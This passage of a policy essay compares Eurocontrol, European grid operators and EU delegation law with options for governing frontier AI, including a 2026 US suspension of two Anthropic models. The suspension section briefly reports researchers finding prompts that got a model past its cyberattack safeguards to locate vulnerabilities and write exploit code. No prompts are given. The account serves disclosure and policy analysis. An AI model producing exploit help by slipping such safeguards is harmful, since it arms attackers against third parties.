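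In 1981 the members revised the convention to match what they were doing. The new text, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocol amending the EUROCONTROL International Convention* (1987), replaced joint control with co-operation that made "due allowance for defence needs". Eurocontrol could now run traffic services only for a government that asked, and had to apply that government's regulations. Common plans needed a unanimous vote and were binding, but a government could depart from one if "overriding national considerations" prevented it from complying. It had to explain why, and within six months the members had to revise the plan or decide whether to attach conditions to the departure. That decision also had to be unanimous, so the departing government could veto any conditions.

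The European Union tried again in 2004 with the Single European Sky, a set of common rules on safety, performance and charges. It required governments to group their airspace into blocks drawn without regard to national borders. One block, FABEC, covers six countries, including France and Germany, and 55 per cent of Europe's flights. DAC Luxembourg, the country's aviation authority, calls it a "coordination platform" in an anniversary statement, *15 years of FABEC* (2025). National providers still control the traffic, and a 2024 reform left them in place.

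When too many aircraft are heading for the same sector, Eurocontrol delays some on the ground by giving them later take-off times. It does this for the whole continent, but national providers tell it how many aircraft each of their sectors can take.

### Defence, revenue, labour and liability

Air forces need airspace for training and must be able to intercept an intruder without asking a foreign controller for permission. Governments also want to be able to close their airspace within hours, as the United States did on 11 September 2001.

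Revenue is a smaller obstacle. An airline pays each country it flies over according to a common formula:

charge = (kilometres flown ÷ 100) × √(maximum take-off weight in tonnes ÷ 50) × national unit rate

An airline pays €360 to fly a 72-tonne aircraft 500 kilometres through a country with a unit rate of €60 (a distance factor of 5 × a weight factor of 1.2 × €60). A straighter route can therefore move income from one country to another. But Eurocontrol already collects these charges and passes the money on, so governments could agree on a way to compensate countries that lose income.

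Merging air traffic control centres across borders is hard partly because it would threaten some jobs. The civil providers in the six-country block employed 17,700 people, 5,400 of them controllers, according to *FABEC Project West*, an account that Britain's air traffic company, NATS, wrote when the block was new. Controllers can stop a country's air traffic by striking, and French controllers went on strike in June 2013 over proposals to speed up the Single European Sky. When governments consolidated the Eurocontrol convention in a later protocol, Belgium attached a declaration, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Aviation Act 2006* (2006), stressing dialogue between employers and unions.

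Liability became a practical problem in July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A Swiss company was controlling that airspace from Zurich. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline involved because no valid treaty had transferred the task to the Swiss. Germany appealed, and in 2009 it changed its constitution to allow certain foreign providers of air traffic control. Laws can settle liability and payments can settle revenue, but neither can settle defence, because a government cannot promise in advance to leave its airspace open in an emergency it has not foreseen.

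### One frequency, many operators

Continental Europe's power grid joins 25 countries at a common frequency of 50 hertz (Meyer, 2018, *How a Mysterious Case of 'Missing Energy' Caused Europe's Clocks to Run*). If consumption exceeds generation anywhere, generators slow down slightly everywhere. Nobody runs the grid centrally. Each national operator compares the power crossing its borders with the agreed schedule, and if its area draws 100 megawatts more than scheduled, the operator must find another 100 megawatts.

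This arrangement failed in early 2018. Kosovo had declared independence from Serbia ten years earlier, but Serbia did not recognise it, and the Serbian operator was still responsible for balancing an area that included Kosovo's grid. When Kosovo's grid ran short of electricity, neither operator made up the shortfall. The Serbian operator said its Kosovan counterpart was constantly taking electricity it had not contracted for. The Kosovan operator blamed the north of Kosovo, where about 40,000 Serbs refused to pay bills to the Kosovo authorities, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

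By 6 March the missing energy had reached 113 gigawatt-hours, according to ENTSO-E (2018), the association of European grid operators. That is an average of about 94 megawatts over the 50 days since mid-January, the output of a small power station. The shortfall lowered the average frequency slightly, so ovens and radio alarms that keep time by counting mains cycles had fallen almost six minutes behind. Six minutes in 50 days is one part in 12,000, which puts the average frequency at about 49.996 hertz.

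After the withdrawals stopped in March, the first remedy was to run the grid slightly fast. At 50.01 hertz a clock gains about 17 seconds a day, so recovering six minutes takes three weeks. ENTSO-E estimated that replacing the energy would cost between €4.5 million and €5.6 million, according to the Australian Energy Council, and asked who would pay. The dispute continued, and the clocks fell behind again in July. ENTSO-E warned that it could suspend Serbia, according to a news report carried by UNMIK, the United Nations mission in Kosovo. ANSA's *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute* (2018) reported that correction now began automatically once the clocks were 60 seconds out.

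A lasting settlement came only in 2020, when continental Europe's grid operators approved an agreement despite Serbian objections. It made Kosovo's operator responsible for balancing its own area, in a block with Albania, and took effect that December. The operators moved a technical boundary without having to decide whether Kosovo was a state. But they could not make anyone in northern Kosovo pay for electricity, and the governments of Serbia and Kosovo still had to negotiate billing there.

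### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. The problem was voltage, which has to be controlled locally, unlike frequency, which is common to the whole grid. In October 2025 an expert panel of grid operators and regulators from across Europe reported that voltage had risen sharply in Spain and that power plants had disconnected, which raised the voltage further and made more plants disconnect.

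Europe's common rules on voltage left a good deal to each country. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where the limit in most of the continent was 420. Many of its wind and solar plants also ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found in June 2025 that the national operator had scheduled too few plants able to control voltage, and that some of those plants had not done what the rules required. The operator rejected the criticism of its planning.

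The European panel could collect data from every company involved and recommend changes, but it could not assign liability or run the Spanish grid. Portugal lost electricity even though the failure began in the Spanish grid, over which it had no authority. National operators restored the supply by early the next morning, using electricity from France and Morocco.

### How far does the pattern hold?

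In both networks, governments delegated common rules, long-term planning and data exchange, but kept ownership, daily operation and emergency powers. Two exceptions suggest when more delegation is possible. The Maastricht states handed over daily operation, but three of them were so small that jets crossed their airspace quickly, and Germany included only a small part of its own. Eurocontrol's control over take-off times works because an overloaded sector delays everyone and no single country can see the whole queue of flights.

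Governments can also own infrastructure jointly. Governments and telephone companies owned communications satellites through Intelsat from 1964 until they privatised it in 2001. Few countries could have launched their own satellites in 1964, so most members gave up nothing they already had by joining. Even so, the United States' representative began with more than half the votes.

For most countries, frontier AI resembles early satellites in that they have little computing infrastructure of their own, so pooling it would be comparatively easy. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU share computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The United States and China, however, would be giving up something they already have. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate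 by the research firm Epoch AI that the two countries control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

AI also lacks the physical connection that makes grid operators depend on each other. An operator that mismanages its part of a grid disrupts supply to its own customers as well as its neighbours'. But a government can, at least in principle, cut off foreign access to a model and keep it running at home.

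### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

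On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

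The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department used a procedure for telling a company privately that it needs a licence. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. It was also unclear whether anything had been exported. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers, but the essay considers this argument weak because the rules do not count potential access to a technology as a release.

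Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic did this testing itself, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites press reports that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading.

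Allied governments had no say. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. Nolan reports that a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost the model, and that French politicians called for technology that no foreign government could shut off. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", The Decoder reported.

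*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

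Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. An international body could maintain a scale like this, preferably with less influence from the companies whose products it would grade. A shared scale might have shown in June that the finding was minor, but Washington would still have had the power to issue the order.

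Governments could still attach conditions to such a power. Eurocontrol's members may put national considerations first, but they have to give their reasons and submit to a review. A similar rule for AI would let a government cut off access in an emergency but require it to explain its decision to the countries affected. Six months would be far too long for that review, since the whole suspension lasted less than three weeks.

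### Chips and the San Francisco Declaration

American control over chips reaches beyond American territory. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because factories in Taiwan and elsewhere depend on American software and equipment. Other governments also restrict exports. The Netherlands, for example, licenses exports of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, which only a Dutch company makes.

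The US government has repeatedly changed its controls on chip exports without needing anyone else's agreement. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports country by country and restricted the export of some model weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, saying that it had "stifled American innovation". In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. An international body that relied on American chip controls to enforce a standard would be unable to penalise violations whenever the US government chose to allow the sales. Proposals to use chips to verify limits on AI training would depend on the same few governments.

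The United States has begun to co-ordinate with partners, though not through a universal organisation. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026). The declaration sets out a shared security framework for AI supply chains, which also covers ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use it as leverage. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

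The leaders of Australia and Singapore had also signed the September Call for an international institution, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The two commitments are compatible as long as the institution sets standards and checks compliance while governments decide who gets the chips. They would conflict if the institution told a member of Pax Silica to supply a country that the United States wanted to exclude.

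## What does the European Union show about delegation above the state?

The European Union has more authority over its members than any other international organisation. Most EU laws pass if the European Parliament approves them and 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for them in the Council. The Court of Justice can fine a government that does not comply. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million for ignoring a judgment on asylum, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply. When Hungary did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from the country's EU funds.

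These powers belong to courts and political institutions. EU law limits how far those institutions can hand decisions to technical bodies.

### Scrap metal and short selling

The basic limit on delegation comes from a 1958 dispute about scrap metal. To stop expensive imports from driving up the price of scrap, the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, made steelmakers that used scrap pay into a fund that covered the extra cost of imports. It left two private companies in Brussels to run the scheme and set the contributions. When two Italian steelmakers, both called Meroni, did not pay, the High Authority issued enforceable demands. Patrin (2021) recounts in *Analysis of the Meroni cases (9/56 and 10/56)* that the steelmakers complained that nobody had properly explained the sums. The High Authority answered that it had not given full reasons because it had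 delegated the work.

The Court annulled the demands. If the High Authority had run the scheme itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish its data, and it could not escape those duties by delegating. The Court also held more generally that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can review against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the delegate makes economic policy.

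Patrin's study of the court archives shows that the Court itself added the second point. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, was mainly concerned with whether companies could still challenge decisions that the High Authority had delegated. A narrow mandate would be enough for an AI body if the problem were only discretion, but if the problem is legal protection, even a body with a narrow mandate needs a court that can review its decisions.

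The Court applied the test to a modern regulator in 2014. Two years earlier, the EU had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict or ban short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own and hope to buy them later at a lower price, in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the power, arguing partly that it gave ESMA too much political discretion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013) also recommended annulment, but on the ground that the power went beyond harmonising national laws.

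In its *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld ESMA's power because of the conditions attached to it. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border implications, and only if national regulators had done nothing or too little. It had to consult the EU's board on systemic risk, notify the national regulators, consider the harm to the market, and review each measure at least every three months. Deciding what counts as a threat still takes judgement, so the Court in effect accepted more discretion than its 1958 wording suggests. Simoncini (2025) notes that a 1981 judgment, Romano, had ruled out regulatory powers for agencies. In 2014 the Court held that the treaties now allow agencies to adopt rules of general application.

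ESMA first used the power in March 2020, when share prices fell at the start of the pandemic. It lowered the threshold for reporting short positions from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent of a company's share capital, and let the measure lapse a year later. National regulators, not ESMA, imposed the bans on short selling in France, Italy and several other countries.

By the same reasoning, the EU could probably let an agency suspend an AI model that failed a specified test, subject to a time limit and an appeal, but it could not let the agency decide how much AI risk Europeans should accept.

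### From a request to a presumption

The AI Act sets general requirements for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, and harmonised standards supply the detail. The first AI standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management.

The process began in May 2023, when the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They could have refused, but they accepted and gave the work to their joint AI committee, JTC 21, whose experts come from companies, universities and civil society.

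Commission officials attend the committee's meetings. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as observers who do not take part in drafting. But Hennessy and Mügge found in *European standardization in flux* that the EU had been unusually active in the working groups, especially on fundamental rights.

The committee could not simply adopt the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission considered the standard's goals and definitions different from the AI Act's. The Commission's request allows the committee to use international standards only if they fit the Act and "Union values and principles". Even if a world body agreed on an AI standard by consensus, the EU could therefore still want its own.

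National standards bodies vote on a finished draft first in a public enquiry, where they can also comment, and then normally in a formal vote. The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If a standard is approved, every national body must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any existing national standard that conflicts with it, even if that body voted against the text.

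The Commission then checks whether the standard covers what the law requires, usually with help from outside consultants. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Only the citation gives a standard its legal effect. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. An authority that disagrees has to prove that they don't comply. A provider can comply another way, but it then has to show that it does, as it must for human oversight and every other requirement that still has no cited standard.

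If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, subject to a vote by a committee of national officials. Following these specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject. This power gives the Commission some leverage over the standards bodies, but to use it the Commission would need much of the expertise it sought from them.

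### Private documents with legal force

Two judgments have made harmonised standards look more like law. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, and the floors cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for the rock. In 2016 the Court agreed to do so, holding that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private organisation wrote it. But the standard did not determine the outcome of the contract dispute, which remained a matter for Irish law.

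The second case was about who may read the standards. Standards bodies own the copyright in their texts and sell them for income. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the groups, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The ruling did not abolish the copyright. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) warns that the public may be able to request the AI standards too, and standards bodies will need another source of income if fewer people buy them.

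Harmonised standards fit uneasily with Meroni because private committees write documents that have legal effects. The usual defence is that companies may choose not to follow the standards and that the Commission decides whether to cite them. This defence works only if the Commission reviews the standards seriously, which takes time. Some of the choices are also political. Hennessy and Mügge ask how much bias in an AI system is acceptable, and technical expertise alone cannot answer that.

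### The missed deadlines

The Commission's original deadline for all the AI standards was April 2025. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays, so on 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. That September the committee gave national officials a different date, August 2026, and said it expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of that year, according to slides in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

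In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition.

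EN 18286 met that target, but other important standards were still drafts well into 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft on risk management went to national bodies for enquiry only in May 2026. The draft on cybersecurity went to enquiry the same month, and the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a publication date in January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. One of the published documents is a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, a subject outside the ten areas the Commission requested.

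The committee blamed the delay on the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many new experts who had never drafted a standard. Hennessy and Mügge put its membership at more than 1,000, the largest of any CEN and CENELEC committee. The Commission had also sent its first request more than a year before the AI Act was final, so experts started work on standards for a law that was still changing. None of these problems required conflict between governments, and the standards were late even though governments had already agreed on the Act.

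The late standards then led the EU to postpone the law's high-risk duties. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. Six days before the first of those dates, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late standards as a main reason, but also mentions late common specifications and governments that had not set up their national authorities in time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had also lobbied for a two-year pause.

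The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the dates above. Governments and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead. This was probably wise, because otherwise a slow committee, or companies that benefited from its slowness, could have delayed the duties further.

### The code of practice

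The EU used a quicker method for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. They began in September 2024, took comments from about 1,000 participants and published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The process took less than ten months, compared with almost three and a half years for EN 18286 from request to citation.

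The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

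A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give a presumption of conformity. The 2026 Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU. Some of the code's wording is also loose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Most of it interprets one measure, for which it offers a detailed checklist.

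The Act is binding whether or not a company signs. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

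The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision, with some exceptions, to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Meroni limits on delegating power to outside bodies do not apply to it. The EU has therefore kept the most discretionary decisions about frontier models inside a political institution and used outside experts mainly to write the code of practice.

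The code took less time partly because it needed fewer approvals. National standards bodies did not vote on it, and a company that disliked the text could decline to sign instead of delaying the draft. One of the largest developers did decline. The code also covered a narrower group of companies than the high-risk standards, which have to work for products as different as medical devices and recruitment software.

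### Without a common court or market

A world body could copy part of the EU's system without becoming supranational. Governments could agree on aims, ask a standards committee for the details, and each check the result before citing it in their own law. But when the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, the citation takes effect in 27 countries at once, and no member can withdraw it alone. If 27 independent governments each cited a world standard, any of them could drop it after an election, so companies would have less reason to spend money on following it.

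The court would be harder to replace. In the Meroni case, two private companies won a binding judgment against the executive that was demanding their money. A world body with the power to suspend a model would need to give developers a way to appeal, and the United States and China would have to respect the result. They might accept arbitration on a narrow question, such as whether a laboratory had followed the agreed test method. Governments would more likely insist on a veto over anything broader, and the body would then lose the independence that makes a trustee useful.

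The EU could also change its deadlines by majority vote. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it was law eight months later. A treaty on frontier AI would usually be slower to amend, so its drafters would need to decide in advance what applies if a standard is late. For example, appointed experts could write a provisional text, and the code of practice suggests that they could do so in under a year.

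The code had a binding law behind it, however. Even without signing, Meta had to meet the Act's requirements to sell its models in Europe. A similar code from a world body would put little pressure on a company unless its own government, or the government of a market it needed, had passed such a law.

Losing a vote or a court case is also easier for EU members to accept because they gain so much from the other benefits of membership. Britain lost the ESMA case and remained subject to the agency's power until it had left both the EU and the single market. A world body that dealt only with AI would have far less to offer a government it had overruled.

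Even the EU's members limit what they delegate. The treaties leave national security to each government, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Members kept this power even though most of them are military allies. The United States and China are rivals, so they would have much stronger reasons to keep it.

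## Who has the right to decide a technical standard?

When Britain challenged ESMA's power over short selling, it complained partly that the agency would be making political choices. Critics say the same of the committees that write AI standards. The Court of Justice could decide whether ESMA's power was legal, but political theorists ask the broader question of whether a body that makes rules is legitimate, meaning that people who dislike a rule still have good reason to accept it. Obedience alone does not show legitimacy, since a small country may adopt the Basel rules only because investors expect it to.

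### Grounds for accepting a rule

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people a decision affects have a say in it. One way to test an AI standard's input legitimacy is to ask how an objection from someone it will affect, such as a job applicant whose CV a program will screen, could have reached its drafters. Output legitimacy depends on results, so the test is whether applicants are better off with the standard than without it.

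In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, who studies European politics, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on an open and fair procedure. An outsider should be able to find out who took part, what they proposed and why the committee rejected the alternatives. Good results can partly make up for a lack of say, as they do for a central bank that keeps inflation low. Schmidt argued that a good procedure cannot make up for a lack of say or for poor results in the same way, but a secretive or corrupt procedure can discredit a body that gives people a say and produces good results.

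In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a test specifically for international bodies. A body must be minimally morally acceptable, meaning it does not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide a comparative benefit, something valuable that states could not get without it, and there must be no clearly better arrangement within reach. It must also have institutional integrity, meaning its conduct matches the procedures and goals it professes. Buchanan and Keohane wanted these bodies to release enough information for outsiders to check whether they meet these conditions, and to let critics challenge their goals.

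None of these conditions requires global democracy. Buchanan and Keohane argued that democracy needs elections, voters who see themselves as one public, and institutions that keep those voters informed. The world has no such public, and nobody knows how to create one soon, so insisting on global democracy would mean rejecting every existing international body, including the useful ones. But Buchanan and Keohane did not think the consent of governments was enough either, because many governments do not represent their people and weak ones often have little real choice.

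A club of rich countries can meet the comparative benefit condition quite easily, since outsiders may gain more from its standard than from having none. Integrity is harder to fake, and many complaints about AI standards bodies concern integrity.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until the residual risk, meaning what remains after all precautions, is "acceptable". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, points out in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the standards committees now have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

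Suppose a company tests a program for screening job applications on 5,000 qualified men and 5,000 qualified women. The program wrongly rejects 200 of the men (4 per cent) and 300 of the women (6 per cent). Statistics can show that this gap of 2 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.1 to 2.9 points. Now suppose the company can adjust the program so that it wrongly rejects 275 men and 275 women. This closes the gap but raises the total number of wrongful rejections from 500 to 550.

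Which version of the hiring program is better depends on whether it matters more to reject fewer qualified people or to treat men and women alike, and more testing would not settle that. Someone also has to decide whether to compare men with women or, say, older applicants with younger ones, and whether the program has to be fair or only fairer than the recruiters it replaces. How much evidence a company needs before it may sell the program is also partly a choice of values, because a strict requirement keeps out some good products and a loose one lets in some bad ones.

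A committee can avoid these choices by standardising the process instead of the outcome, but the company then makes them. The committee might require the company to set a limit for acceptable risk, record its reasons and check the program against the limit. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can follow every step of such a procedure and still sell a harmful system.

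Values also enter through definitions. In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert on both the European and international AI committees said that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit, and that nobody on the international committee had objected to it until the Europeans needed a text to support a law. Agreeing on vocabulary is mostly a coordination problem, but the definition of a word like "risk" affects how much protection people get.

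Plenty of the work is still technical. Some questions have better and worse answers whatever one thinks about fairness, such as how many test cases a company needs to detect a gap of a given size, or how to keep the test data out of the training data.

### Parliaments or experts?

Drink-driving laws show how a parliament can make the value judgment and leave the measurement to specialists. Sweden's limit is 0.2 parts of alcohol per thousand parts of blood, and Germany's general limit is 0.5. Laboratories in both countries can measure a driver's blood alcohol the same way. The limits differ because the two parliaments weighed safety against convenience differently, and voters who dislike the result can elect someone else.

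Voters cannot remove a standards committee, and statisticians know no more than anyone else about how much unfairness a society should tolerate. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that governments cannot hand decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations.

Defenders of expert bodies can argue on practical grounds, without claiming that experts have better values. A standard for a complex AI system involves hundreds of small choices, most of which legislators cannot foresee. A statutory limit may also depend on a test that becomes useless within a year, while amending the statute takes much longer. Giorgi herself accepts that a law containing all the technical details would be even more complex. Corporations influence parliaments too. Corporate Europe Observatory says that industry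 lobbying severely weakened the AI Act.

The case for letting parliaments decide is stronger when the alternative is an international body, because its experts are even further from the people their decisions affect. But a national parliament answers only to its own voters, and if it sets a lenient limit for models that can help with cyberattacks, the victims may well be abroad. For a hiring program, whose harm mostly stays within one country, an international committee could standardise the test and let each parliament set the limit. For dangers that cross borders, governments would have to negotiate the limit themselves. Experts could tell them how much risk each option leaves, but should not choose for them.

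### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of the people who write European AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources for members of their AI committee, JTC 21, and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together making up 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent). More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four representatives.

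These figures are rough. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time, and later counts are much higher. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, so the sample may include too many of them. But the official lists that some national committees publish show a similar pattern. Industry had more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4 per cent of the seats in France and two of 89 in Britain.

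The national committees matter because only national standards bodies may decide on standards that the Commission requests. The EU introduced this rule in 2022, after the Commission complained that some multinationals had too many votes in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The rule limits direct corporate voting, but a company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert described realising that people from seven countries who had supported the same point in a meeting all had the same manager.

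Far fewer people draft the standards than the membership figures suggest. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though delegation heads must present the position their national body has agreed on.

The European Commission defends the industry majority as normal for highly technical standards. In written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, it named several societal organisations that take part, including ETUC and 5Rights, a children's rights group (European Commission, 2025). A majority of seats also does not guarantee the result. According to the expert who sits on both committees, American interests and large technology companies pushed hard to make ISO/IEC 42001 the European standard on quality management, but failed. The Commission's objections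 to that standard were probably a major reason.

Less is known about SC 42, the international AI committee of ISO and IEC. By November 2025 it had 51 participating members and 26 observers, according to Hennessy and Mügge. Corporate Europe Observatory found the names of editors for seven SC 42 standards, and six of those editors represented companies. The latest breakdown of participants it could find for ISO as a whole dates from 2004, when non-governmental organisations made up 3 per cent.

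### The cost of a seat

A company or charity usually has to pay a membership fee to a national standards body before it can join the AI committee. Experts cover their own travel, and attending meetings while collecting members' comments is a full-time job, according to Giorgi. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. They have the right to join European working groups but not to vote. ISO and IEC don't give them that right, and Hennessy and Mügge report that some committees there have turned down the workers' organisation, ETUC, and the one for small businesses. A trade union that wins a point in a European working group may therefore have no way to defend it when an international committee takes up the same subject.

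Developing countries face these costs with fewer experts and less money. ISO has more than 170 national members, so over 90 of them neither participate in SC 42 nor observe it. Artigas and Manyika reported a similar gap in *Unlocking AI’s potential for all*. In a sample of major efforts to govern AI outside the UN, seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Those figures date from 2024, when the two co-chaired a UN advisory body.

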